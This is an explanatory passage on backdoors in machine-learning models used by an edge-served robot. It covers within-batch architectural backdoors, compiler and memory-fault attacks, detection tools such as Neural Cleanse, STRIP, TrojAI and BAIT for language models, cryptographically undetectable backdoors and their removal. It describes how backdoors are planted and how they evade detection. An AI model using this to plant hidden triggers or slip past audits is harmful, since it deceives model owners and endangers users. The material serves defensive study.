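A model file records the model's architecture as well as its weights. The architecture is the list of operations the model performs and the connections between them. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by adding a handful of operations to this list. Earlier architectural backdoors changed the model's answer to the input that contained the trigger, whereas this one lets one user's input control the answers that other users receive.

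This attack exploits batching, in which a server collects requests from several users and runs the model on all of them at once to make better use of the hardware. The requests share one array, but a sound model keeps them separate. The added operations check for a trigger in a request and, if it is present, move data between that request and another. The attacker can then replace another user's answer with a chosen one, shift it in a chosen direction, or receive a copy of it.

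Replacing and copying answers always work once the trigger is active, because these operations only move data, so Küchler and colleagues did not test them. They tested the pushing attack on three language models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the backdoor in the layer where it worked best for each model, all the victim's requests drew an apology, the first sign of a refusal. Without the attack, the rates were 0%, 29% and 11%. In the worst layer of one model, the attack succeeded only 9% of the time, but an attacker can try every layer beforehand.

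They say that the same method works on vision models. If so, the robot's frame needs no trigger. The attacker can be another client of the edge server who sends a picture with the trigger, and the robot gets a wrong answer if its frame is in the same batch. A search of the robot's frame for suspicious patterns would find nothing. An auditor who later ran the agreed model on that frame alone would get the correct answer, "stop", and discover the discrepancy, even if the agreed model had contained the backdoor from the start. The same audit would find no discrepancy if the backdoor came from poisoned data.

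The attacker can't choose which requests share a batch, so it's hard to target one particular robot. It's much easier to attack whichever robots happen to have requests in the batch.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the backdoor reliably, because it adjusts the weights and leaves the added operations in place. It may sometimes disable the backdoor by accident, since it can shift the model's internal numbers, which the trigger detector in these experiments sums and compares with a fixed value.

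### Following information through a batch

The same researchers built a checker that examines a model's operations before deployment. It labels each user's input with a number and follows the labels through the whole computation. For every value it stores only the lowest and the highest label among the inputs that could have influenced it. When an operation combines a value labelled (a, b) with one labelled (c, d), the result is labelled

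( min(a, c), max(b, d) )

A number that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1), one that depends only on user 2 has (2, 2), and their sum has (1, 2). The model's weights have a neutral label, (+∞, −∞), which leaves any other label unchanged. The model passes if every part of user 1's output still has the label (1, 1), and likewise for the other users. Later operations can't hide a mixture, because they can never raise a label's first number or lower its second. The check therefore doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like.

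Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It proved that 361 kept users separate and found leakage in 269. The check was inconclusive for the other 1,050, presumably because they failed an earlier step or contained an operation the checker had no rule for. It took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, and the owner only has to run it once.

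The leakage in the 269 files was unintended. All of it came from a form of quantization that rounds numbers to 8 bits on a scale set by the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If the values run from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart. If another user's request stretches the range to between −10 and 10, the gap grows to about 0.08 for everyone in the batch. Another user's request can therefore make the robot's answer less precise even on an honest server, and might change the label when two classes are nearly tied. The researchers think this would be difficult to exploit, but it is another reason why service integrity needs a tolerance.

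The checker's proof holds only for the input sizes tested, so a backdoor that activates at another size could escape. The proof also assumes that the server and the compiler are honest, and it does not cover leaks through timing. It concerns only the separation between users, so TrojanNet would pass, because its module reads a user's picture and changes only that user's answer.

File hashes can detect architectural backdoors, as they can TrojanNet, as long as the hash covers the whole file. But Küchler and colleagues expect the main risk to come from third parties who convert models to other formats and republish them. An honest conversion also changes the hash, so the owner can't tell from a mismatch with the original whether someone has added a backdoor. The owner can convert the original again with trusted tools, or inspect the model's operations, which are much easier to read than millions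 of weights.

### Backdoors from the compiler

Before a model runs, a compiler translates its operations into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2024), Clifford and colleagues put the attack in the compiler, which adds a backdoor to a clean model during translation. According to Küchler and colleagues, nobody can detect this backdoor by sending queries alone.

The backdoor exists only in the compiled program. The model file never changes, so its hash still matches, and inspecting its weights and architecture reveals nothing wrong. A hash of the compiled program could expose the backdoor only if someone compiled the same model for the same chip with a trusted compiler, and if honest compilations produced identical output. The model owner may never see the compiled program, because some servers compile the model each time they load it. The server's operator may not know about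 the backdoor if someone else supplied the doctored compiler.

### Changes in the server's memory

When the service starts, the server loads the model file from disk into memory and then computes with the copy in memory. A hash of the stored file covers only the file on disk, so if somebody later changes the copy in memory, the hash still matches even though the answers are wrong.

A dishonest operator can make such a change with ordinary software. Researchers have looked more closely at attackers who run a program on the same machine but have no permission to alter the model. These attackers use Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which very frequent access to some memory cells flips bits in nearby ones. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced such bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics processor. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and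 Fei, 2026) used bit flips to plant backdoors. *BridgeHammer* targets machines whose main processor shares its memory with a built-in graphics processor, as in many edge devices.

| Attack | Access assumed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues | Program on the same graphics processor, with error correction off | Fell from 71.3% to 0.08% (average of five models) | No backdoor |
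| ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues | Ordinary account on the same machine; knows the model and has tested the memory for weak cells | Fell from 90–94% to between 83% and about 91% | About 90% |
| BridgeHammer, Wang and colleagues | As for ROBBIN, and can pause the inference program | Fell from 92.4% to 86.3% (average of six set-ups) | 88.9% on average |

Lin and colleagues ruined a model by flipping a single bit. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small 16-bit weight multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. A client would quickly notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong, so this attack is closer to sabotage than to targeted falsification. The researchers found eight vulnerable bits on one type of NVIDIA card, the A6000, and none on the two other types they tested.

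A backdoor needs a coordinated set of changes, and the two 2026 attacks show that a neighbour can make them on real hardware. But some of the attacks' success comes from the trigger. In ROBBIN, the trigger is a computed patch that covers about a tenth of the picture. With intact weights, it already misled one classifier 49% of the time and an 8-bit version 62% of the time. The memory faults raised these rates to 90% and 95%. The trigger is therefore partly an adversarial example, so restoring the model's weights doesn't make it harmless.

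The loss of accuracy may also let the owner detect the attack. In BridgeHammer, the loss ranged from half a percentage point to 11 points. A test with a few hundred labelled pictures should reveal an 11-point drop but would probably miss a drop of half a point.

The attack assumes access that may be unrealistic on a well-run server. On an ordinary Linux system, a program can pause another only if it runs under the same user account or has administrator rights, and many operators keep customers in separate accounts. Wang and colleagues tested one Intel desktop processor and leave other platforms, including NVIDIA's Jetson boards for robots and edge devices, to future work.

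Error correction in the A6000's memory repairs single flipped bits, but it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Giving each customer a separate graphics processor, or a separate section of a shared processor's memory, also prevents the attack. Roy and colleagues propose keeping the model out of memory pages (the fixed-size blocks in which a system allocates memory) known to be weak. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy and cut the trigger's success to what it achieves on its own. The share of pages the model must avoid depends on the memory module, and ranged from 7% to 61% on the three they tested.

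Restarting the service removes the backdoor, since the server loads a clean copy of the model from disk, but it also destroys the evidence. An investigator who loads the stored file onto another machine will find a clean model, even if the service gave wrong answers for weeks.

A hash can detect the change if the server computes it over the weights in memory. Wang and colleagues did this immediately before the first query. The hash took 2.4 milliseconds for their smallest model and 206 for a model of 24.3 mebibytes. A robot that sends ten frames a second allows 100 milliseconds per frame, so the server couldn't check the larger model before every answer and would miss a fault that occurred between checks. The operator's own software computes the hash, so the check protects an honest operator from a neighbour but not the client from a dishonest operator.

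## How backdoors are looked for, and what is missed

A model owner's usual check on a finished model is its accuracy on test pictures that played no part in training. Suppose a classifier labels 94% of 10,000 clean test pictures correctly. If the pictures are a random sample, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be half a point higher or lower. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's single-pixel backdoor cost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and an owner can't distinguish a loss of that size from luck in the choice of pictures. To make it stand out by two standard errors, the owner would need about 56,000 pictures. They would also need to know exactly how accurate the model would have been without the backdoor, which nobody does.

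Even an unlimited supply of clean pictures wouldn't help much, because none of them contains the trigger, so a model whose backdoor works every time can get the same score as a model with no backdoor. Checking accuracy on each class separately catches clumsy attacks. With 1,000 pictures per class, the standard error is 0.75 points, small enough to reveal the losses of 4 to 12 points on speed-limit signs in the *BadNets* models. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.01 points, would probably pass that test too.

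An inspector therefore has to look for something other than mistakes on clean pictures, and the method depends on what the inspector can access. Whoever trained the model has the training data, the model owner and the edge operator have the weights, and a client can usually only send queries and read the answers.

### Inspecting the training data

Spectral signatures, a method published in 2018, looks for doctored pictures in the training set. The owner first trains a network on the suspect data. For every picture labelled "bird", say, the owner records the activations of a late layer, which gives one list of numbers per picture, and subtracts the average list for that class. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the direction v in which the lists vary most. Each picture gets the score

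((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is its list of activations and r̄ the class average. The owner deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works when the network has learned to treat the trigger as strong evidence for "bird", so that doctored pictures produce different activations from real birds. If a share η of the class is doctored, and the average activations of doctored and real pictures are a distance Δ apart, the doctored pictures add η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance in the direction between the two averages. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 500 of the 5,450 pictures labelled "bird" were doctored, which adds 0.083Δ². Turner and colleagues' attack with correct labels doctored only 75 pictures in a class of 5,000, which adds 0.015Δ². Ordinary differences, such as the one between flying and perching birds, can easily add more variance than that, and the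 method then deletes the wrong pictures.

The owner also has to guess how many pictures an attacker might have doctored. The original method deletes one and a half times that number from every class, since the owner doesn't know which class is the target. Protecting against 500 doctored pictures therefore means deleting 7,500 pictures, or 15% of CIFAR-10's training pictures. The method examines only training pictures, so it can't find a backdoor that came from altered training code or a downloaded model.

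### Reconstructing the trigger

An owner who has only the finished model can try to work out what its trigger would look like, an approach called trigger inversion. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse (2019), assumes that a backdoor reduces how much an image must change to get the wrong label. Making a model label a picture of a truck as a "bird" normally takes extensive changes to the picture, but in a backdoored model changing a few pixels is enough.

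For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that turns pictures of anything into t. It describes a patch by a pattern p, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave the picture alone) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). It then uses gradient descent to solve

min over m, p of [ Σ L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · p, t) + λ · Σ|m| ]

The first sum runs over a set of clean pictures x and is small when the model classifies all the patched pictures as t. The second sum adds up the mask to measure the size of the patch. The constant λ sets how large the penalty is for a large patch.

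The result is one patch per class, and the owner checks whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose that the median mask on a ten-class model adds up to 60 pixels, and that the median distance from that value is 8 pixels. If the mask for "bird" adds up to only 9 pixels, its anomaly index is

(60 − 9) / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 4.3

where 1.4826 is a standard factor that makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class when the index exceeds 2. The owner then also has a rough picture of the trigger, which is better evidence than a bare alarm.

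Trigger inversion needs some clean pictures and the model's weights, which are used to compute gradients. It also needs one optimisation per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it assumes a small and consistent trigger and has difficulty when several triggers lead to the same label. A faint pattern blended over the whole picture isn't small as measured by the mask. If every class has its own trigger, as in TrojanNet, all the patches may be small, so that no class stands out.

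### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without running the model on any picture. In a typical classifier, the last layer has one row of weights per class. It multiplies a picture's features (the outputs of the previous layer) by each row to get the class scores. In most designs, these features are zero or positive. A backdoor's target class must get the highest score on features from every kind of picture that contains the trigger, while an ordinary class must do so only for its own pictures. The target class's row therefore tends to have unusually many positive weights.

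One test described by Reese and colleagues adds up each row and asks whether the largest sum is an outlier. It uses Dixon's Q, the gap between the largest value and the next, divided by the range of all the values. If ten row sums run from 2.1 to 3.4 except for "bird" at 6.0, then

Q = (6.0 − 3.4) / (6.0 − 2.1) ≈ 0.67

For ten values from a normal distribution, a Q above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the usual 5% level. Clean models also vary with design and dataset, so the threshold is more reliable if the inspector can calibrate it on many models known to be clean or backdoored.

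Other teams computed dozens of statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values, and trained a classifier to learn which of them distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The classifier is fast once trained, but someone must first build hundreds of example models to train it. It also gives only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger. An attacker who knows which test will be used can adjust the weights to pass it. To pass the row-sum test, for instance, the attacker could penalise oversized rows during training.

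### Testing each query

Run-time tests examine the incoming picture instead of the model. In STRIP, the tester makes many copies of the picture and strongly disturbs each one, for example by superimposing a different clean picture on it. If the original is an ordinary stop sign, the model's answers for the copies will vary. If it carries a trigger that works on any picture, nearly all the copies that preserve the trigger will get the attacker's label.

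Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, measure this variation with entropy. For copy n with class probabilities yᵢ,

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

A copy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes has an entropy of about 1.5. If a ten-class model gives one class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11. Over 100 such copies, the sums would be roughly 150 and 11. The tester rejects any picture whose sum is below a threshold, which is set using clean pictures by choosing what share of them to reject by mistake.

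Gao and colleagues tested 28 backdoored models. They report that, on images, the method rejected no clean inputs and missed no triggered ones. With the threshold set to reject 3% of clean inputs, it missed 1.1% of triggered texts and 3.55% of triggered sound clips on average. The method does well against the kind of trigger it was designed for, but it may miss a backdoor that works only on stop signs, because superimposing another picture can hide the features of the sign that the backdoor needs as well as the trigger.

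STRIP doesn't need access to the model's weights, so in principle the robot could use it. But sending 100 copies of each frame at ten frames a second would add 1,000 queries a second, which would undo the speed gained by using a nearby server. The test also relies on the operator to return honest answers. A dishonest operator can paste a trigger into the robot's original frame and leave the disturbed copies alone. The original then gets the false label, while the copies get the varied answers that indicate a clean frame. STRIP is better suited to an honest operator who runs a model of doubtful origin.

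### Cleaning the picture before it leaves

*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a client in the robot's position. The client can't see the model, and extra queries are impractical, so it can only work on the picture. The defence removes anything that resembles a trigger from every picture, in three stages, without first trying to decide whether the picture carries one.

The first stage targets patches such as the yellow square. One network marks the regions that don't fit with the rest of the picture, and another paints over them with plausible content. The second stage targets patterns blended over the whole picture. A network filters out the picture's real content as if it were noise to recover the pattern, then subtracts the pattern from the picture. Finally, a light version of the diffusion-based purification described earlier adds a little random noise to break up faint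 triggers, then removes the noise in 20 steps.

Li and colleagues tried this against 11 published attacks on CIFAR-10. The triggers worked 90% to 100% of the time without the defence and 0.9% to 4.4% of the time with it. The defended model also gave the correct label for 75% to 91% of the triggered pictures, so the robot would usually get the right answer.

However, the defence lowered average accuracy on clean pictures across the 11 models from 92.0% to 87.7%, which means about 50% more mistakes. Its networks also need to be trained on clean pictures similar to the client's own. When Li and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-100 and used them on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by another 5.3 points, although the triggers remained almost as ineffective. As with adversarial training, the client accepts this lower accuracy on every frame, however rare attacks are.

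The defence requires several networks and 20 diffusion steps per frame, which is a lot for the robot's slow processor. Li and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 111 times over earlier methods, but those methods were extremely slow. Running the defence on the edge server would mean trusting the machine it is supposed to guard against. Even if the robot runs it, the server's operator can still add a trigger after the cleaned frame arrives. The defence is therefore useful against the vandal's sticker, as long as the backdoor responds to something foreign in the picture. A trigger such as a rare car colour is part of the scene, so the defence has nothing to remove.

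### How well detection worked in TrojAI

In most papers on backdoor detection, researchers test their method on models they built themselves. The best independent evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. In the programme's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier, with its weights but without its training data, and wants to know whether to trust it.

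The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several partners. Over the programme, they built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection. In each round, the teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. They submitted the detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on hidden models, using machines with no network connection. Most rounds also had a reserve set of models to check whether the teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden set through repeated submissions.

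The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best figures that Reese and colleagues list for the two main approaches in selected rounds.

| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
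| Image classification | February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic analysis | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

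Detection works on many models, but neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion is reliably better than the other. Weight analysis did well on small models and on models fine-tuned from a known original, where an inspector can subtract the original's weights and study the difference, but it did worse as models grew. Trigger inversion took far more computation and worked better on large models. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

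A high AUC is less reassuring in ordinary use than in a contest where half the models have backdoors. Suppose that 1 in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those while falsely flagging 10% of the clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it flags 9 backdoored ones and 99 clean ones, so 11 of every 12 alarms are false. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI too. A detector could mistake a badly trained class for a backdoor, or find a patch that fools the model even though nobody planted a backdoor. The programme calls these accidental weaknesses natural Trojans. An attacker can exploit them in the same way, so a warning about one is still useful, but it doesn't show whether anybody tampered with the model.

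The detectors also generalised poorly. The evaluators ran the submissions for three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others. Another team's detectors became more general, and by the last round some worked well on two rounds and passably on the third. Adapting a detector to a different field, such as from images to text, took substantial new work even when the underlying idea stayed the same. Detectors often scored much better on the models supplied for development than on the hidden ones. They did about as well on the reserve set as on the hidden set, so repeated submissions had apparently not inflated the scores.

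An owner with a single suspect model is in a weaker position than the teams, who usually had dozens or hundreds of labelled example models made by the same process as the test models. In some later rounds, NIST supplied only one clean and one backdoored example to imitate the owner's situation. The contest also left out backdoors in the architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare a model's design with the published one. That is reasonable for a standard design, but the scores don't measure how well detectors find attacks like TrojanNet.

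In the question-answering and language-model rounds, NIST admitted a backdoored model only if its triggers worked most of the time. Attackers who can try repeatedly don't need such reliable triggers, so the evaluators also ran the detectors on leftover models with weaker backdoors. The median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 on the leftover question-answering models, whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official models had to exceed 0.75. But on 12 language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the scores of four detectors that had been perfect in the official round varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

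### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in a language model than in an image classifier, because text is made of separate tokens, so gradient descent can't adjust a word slightly. A team from Purdue University won TrojAI's language-model detection rounds with BAIT, a method that avoids this problem by searching for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger.

A language model predicts each token from those before it. If an attacker trains a model to reply "click this link for more information" after a trigger, the training also makes "this" very likely after "click", "link" very likely after "click this", and so on, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of a reply, appending it to each of a set of harmless prompts. It reports a backdoor if the model then continues with nearly the same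 text whatever the prompt, with high probability at each step.

The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, including three that it had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and could reach only through queries. The average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task. BAIT also ranked all 12 hidden models in the TrojAI round correctly.

Despite that perfect score, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The backdoors in that round produced one fixed sentence, which is what BAIT looks for, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or obey any harmful request has no single output to find. BAIT would presumably also miss the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, since random tokens can't be predicted from one another. The trigger may also be a topic instead of a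 phrase, such as computer science in work that Reese and colleagues cite.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Finding better tests might not fix all of the failures so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test exists for some backdoors, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

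"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell the delivered model from one trained honestly. In the black-box version of this definition the customer can only query the model, while in the white-box version the customer can also read every weight.

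Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check it. Without the secret key, forging a valid signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. The attacker treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature z, and adds a checking routine to the model:

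- if z is a valid signature of m, return the attacker's answer;
- otherwise, return the original model's answer.

In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common signature of 512 bits would fit into the last binary digits of 512 of the 150,528 values, and nobody would see the change. An ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ amounts to forging a signature, so testing more pictures won't help. The signature is also different for every picture, so someone who intercepts a signed picture can't reuse its signature on another. This makes the backdoor more secure for its owner than one triggered by a fixed hidden code, as in the steganographic attack described earlier.

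The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The guarantee that the backdoor can't be detected applies only to customers who just send queries. Someone who reads the model's code may well see the checking routine, although Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build it from ordinary network layers.

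Their white-box result is more surprising and much narrower. It concerns a training method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The method draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows it faithfully, on the customer's own data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. The trainer chooses them so that adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since

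cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz)

every term changes sign, and so does the answer. To distinguish the doctored random numbers from honest ones, a customer would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Spectral methods fail here along with all other efficient ones. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of a more common type, which relies on a less established assumption about finding hidden structure in random data.

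This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. The trigger is always the same key, so anyone who obtains a picture both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. This is true in the sense that no test can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of every possible backdoor. Ordinary backdoors may still be easy to find, because the theorems show only that some undetectable backdoors exist. *BadNets* isn't one of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that spectral methods would expose most backdoors planted through poisoned data. The white-box proofs also cover only shallow networks whose first layer stays random, whereas practical image classifiers have many layers and training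 adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to such networks.

The black-box theorem is the relevant one for the robot, because a client never sees the weights. If a competent attacker has built a signature check into the agreed model, the robot can't find it by testing, however many queries it sends.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

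Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a way around their own result: neutralising any backdoor without looking for it. Their method adds random noise to the input several times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If two inputs are much closer together than the noise level σ, their averages are almost the same, so a small change can no longer flip the answer. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even for one designed maliciously, and a client needs only a fixed number of queries. The method stays accurate on clean inputs if the correct answer changes smoothly between inputs, but accuracy declines as σ grows.

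Random noise in the last digits of a picture would certainly destroy the signature described above. But the attacker can encode the signature redundantly so that it survives moderate noise, though this requires a larger change to the picture. An attacker who knows the noise level σ can choose the amount of redundancy accordingly. The method cannot defend against a visible patch. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels can move a picture by a distance of up to √27, or about 5.2, whereas changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by only about 1.7. Enough noise to cover the patch would probably make the classifier useless.

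A model owner can instead try to remove a backdoor by changing the weights, for example by training the model further on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because any network can be rewritten as a slightly larger one that gives identical answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network stores its weights redundantly, so changing any single one has no effect. An attacker could hide a backdoor in such a network, but an owner who tried to fine-tune it would see that training had no effect, which should make them suspicious.

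More drastic retraining works better against ordinary backdoors. A method called selective amnesia first trains the suspect model on clean pictures with random labels, until neither its proper task nor the backdoor works. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. This restores the proper task but not the backdoor, because none of these pictures has a trigger. In reported tests, the method outperformed earlier ones on images and text.

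TrojAI tested removal as well as detection, and scored it by

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

where ASR is the attack success rate. For clean models, which were mixed in with the backdoored ones, the first factor counts as 1. On the leaderboard for language models in late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its treatment. The example program that NIST supplied as a template scored 0.45. One team cut the triggers' success to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is what guessing would achieve. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal without damage remains unsolved, and that a defender can't be sure a treated model is clean.

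Preventing the backdoor is sometimes easier than removing it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply or certify the random numbers, since otherwise the trainer could use doctored ones, as in the white-box attack. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits only a customer who already knows which algorithm and data to use and is just buying computing power. It also doesn't protect against doctored pictures in the agreed data, because the proof shows only that the trainer ran the algorithm on that data correctly.

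## Backdoors and adversarial examples compared

When the robot gets "speed limit" for a stop sign, it can't tell from the posterior vector whether the model has a backdoor or somebody altered the frame. In both cases the model itself produces the wrong answer, often with high confidence, so nobody has to forge the output afterwards. The attacks differ in the preparation they need, the effort each wrong answer takes and the evidence they leave.

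| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The model, and usually the input too |
| When the attacker acts | At each query, after deployment | Once to plant it, often long before the query; the trigger comes later |
| Access needed | The input, plus the model's parameters, its scores or a similar model | Training data, training code, the model file, the compiler or the server's memory |
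| One pattern for all inputs | Usually not | Usually |
| Cost per wrong answer | Dozens of passes through the model | Almost nothing after planting |
| Persistence | One answer | Until somebody repairs or replaces the model |
| Clean accuracy | Unchanged | Often slightly lower |
| Evidence left | The altered input, if anybody kept it | The model, the doctored data or code, and inputs with the trigger |

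### How the attacks differ

An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has, so the model's file and its hash stay the same. A backdoor adds a new weakness to the model, and most backdoors also need a trigger in the input.

Adversarial examples are used only against a model already in service. According to the 2020 review by Gao and colleagues, an attacker can plant a backdoor at every stage of a model's development and use except testing, when the backdoor has to stay inactive. One person can therefore plant the backdoor and another can trigger it. For example, a labelling contractor who has never seen an edge server can poison the data, and a vandal who knows nothing about machine learning can put the yellow square on the sign. An attacker using adversarial examples has to reach the input and also learn something about the model.

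An adversarial change computed for one frame often fails on the next, whereas a backdoor trigger such as the yellow square works on most stop signs. Gao and colleagues add that triggers withstand changes in viewpoint and lighting better than adversarial examples do. To escape detection, some newer backdoors use triggers that vary from picture to picture according to a fixed rule the model learned in training.

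An adversarial example produces one wrong answer, or several if the attacker sends the same file again. A backdoor keeps working until the owner removes it or replaces the model, or until the server restarts if the backdoor exists only in memory. It may also lower clean accuracy, by between a hundredth of a point and several points in the attacks described earlier. A regular test with labelled pictures therefore has some chance of revealing a backdoor, but it can't reveal adversarial attacks on other people's queries.

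An adversarial example leaves the model on the server unchanged, so an investigator needs the array of numbers that the model received to confirm the attack. If the operator has deleted that array, the only remaining sign is that the model's answer for the client's own copy of the frame is different from the one the client received. A backdoor leaves more evidence, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger has to find it first.

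### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the model takes 10 milliseconds to classify a frame. Each step of projected gradient descent needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as long. A step therefore costs about three forward passes, and an attack with 40 steps takes

40 × 3 × 10 ms = 1,200 ms

The server then runs the model once more on the altered frame, so the answer takes about 1.2 seconds instead of 10 milliseconds. With a backdoor, the server only has to overwrite a few pixels before its usual run, and if the trigger is already in the scene, it does no extra work.

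If a robot sends ten frames a second, an answer that takes 1.2 seconds describes a scene twelve frames old. A robot that expects answers within 100 milliseconds would discard it, and its owner might ask why the server had become so slow. A dozen processors could attack nearly every frame, but every answer would still be late because each step of the attack starts from the result of the previous one.

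The delay protects the client less than these figures suggest. One step and the final run take 40 milliseconds together, and three steps and the final run fit into 100 milliseconds. Against undefended models, one or three steps may well be enough. The attacker can also compute the change on a small copy of the model and rely on transfer. If the copy takes 1 millisecond per frame, 40 steps take 120 milliseconds. While the robot waits at a crossing, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the attacker could compute a change for one frame and add it to the following ones. A client who uploads pictures for overnight processing won't notice an extra second.

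Planting a backdoor also takes computing time. If it takes an hour, the attacker could make 3,000 adversarial examples in the same time, at 1.2 seconds each. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer would do better with an adversarial example, unless they can attach a ready-made module such as TrojanNet in a few seconds.

### One objective for both attacks

Pang and colleagues describe both attacks with a single formula, in which the attacker may change the model, the input or both:

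min over θ of E[ min over x of L(θ, x, t) ]

Here E is the average over the pictures the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and t is the wrong class chosen for each. The altered picture x must stay within a distance ε of the original. The altered parameters θ may change the model's answers to other pictures by no more than δ on average. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the attacker chooses both the altered picture and the parameters.

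Restricting it in different ways gives the familiar attacks:

- If δ is zero, the model can't change, and with a single picture the formula describes an adversarial example.
- If ε is zero, the picture can't change, and the attacker has to alter the model until it misclassifies the untouched picture. Pang and colleagues call this poisoning, in a narrower sense than the data poisoning described earlier.
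- If every picture gets the same change and the same wrong class, the formula describes a backdoor.

An attack has fidelity if the altered picture still looks like the original, and specificity if the altered model classifies all other pictures as before. A successful attack has to give up some fidelity, some specificity or both. Pang and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by giving up a little of each. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they chose a random wrong class, then alternated between altering the picture with projected gradient descent and retraining the model on its original data mixed with copies of the altered picture.

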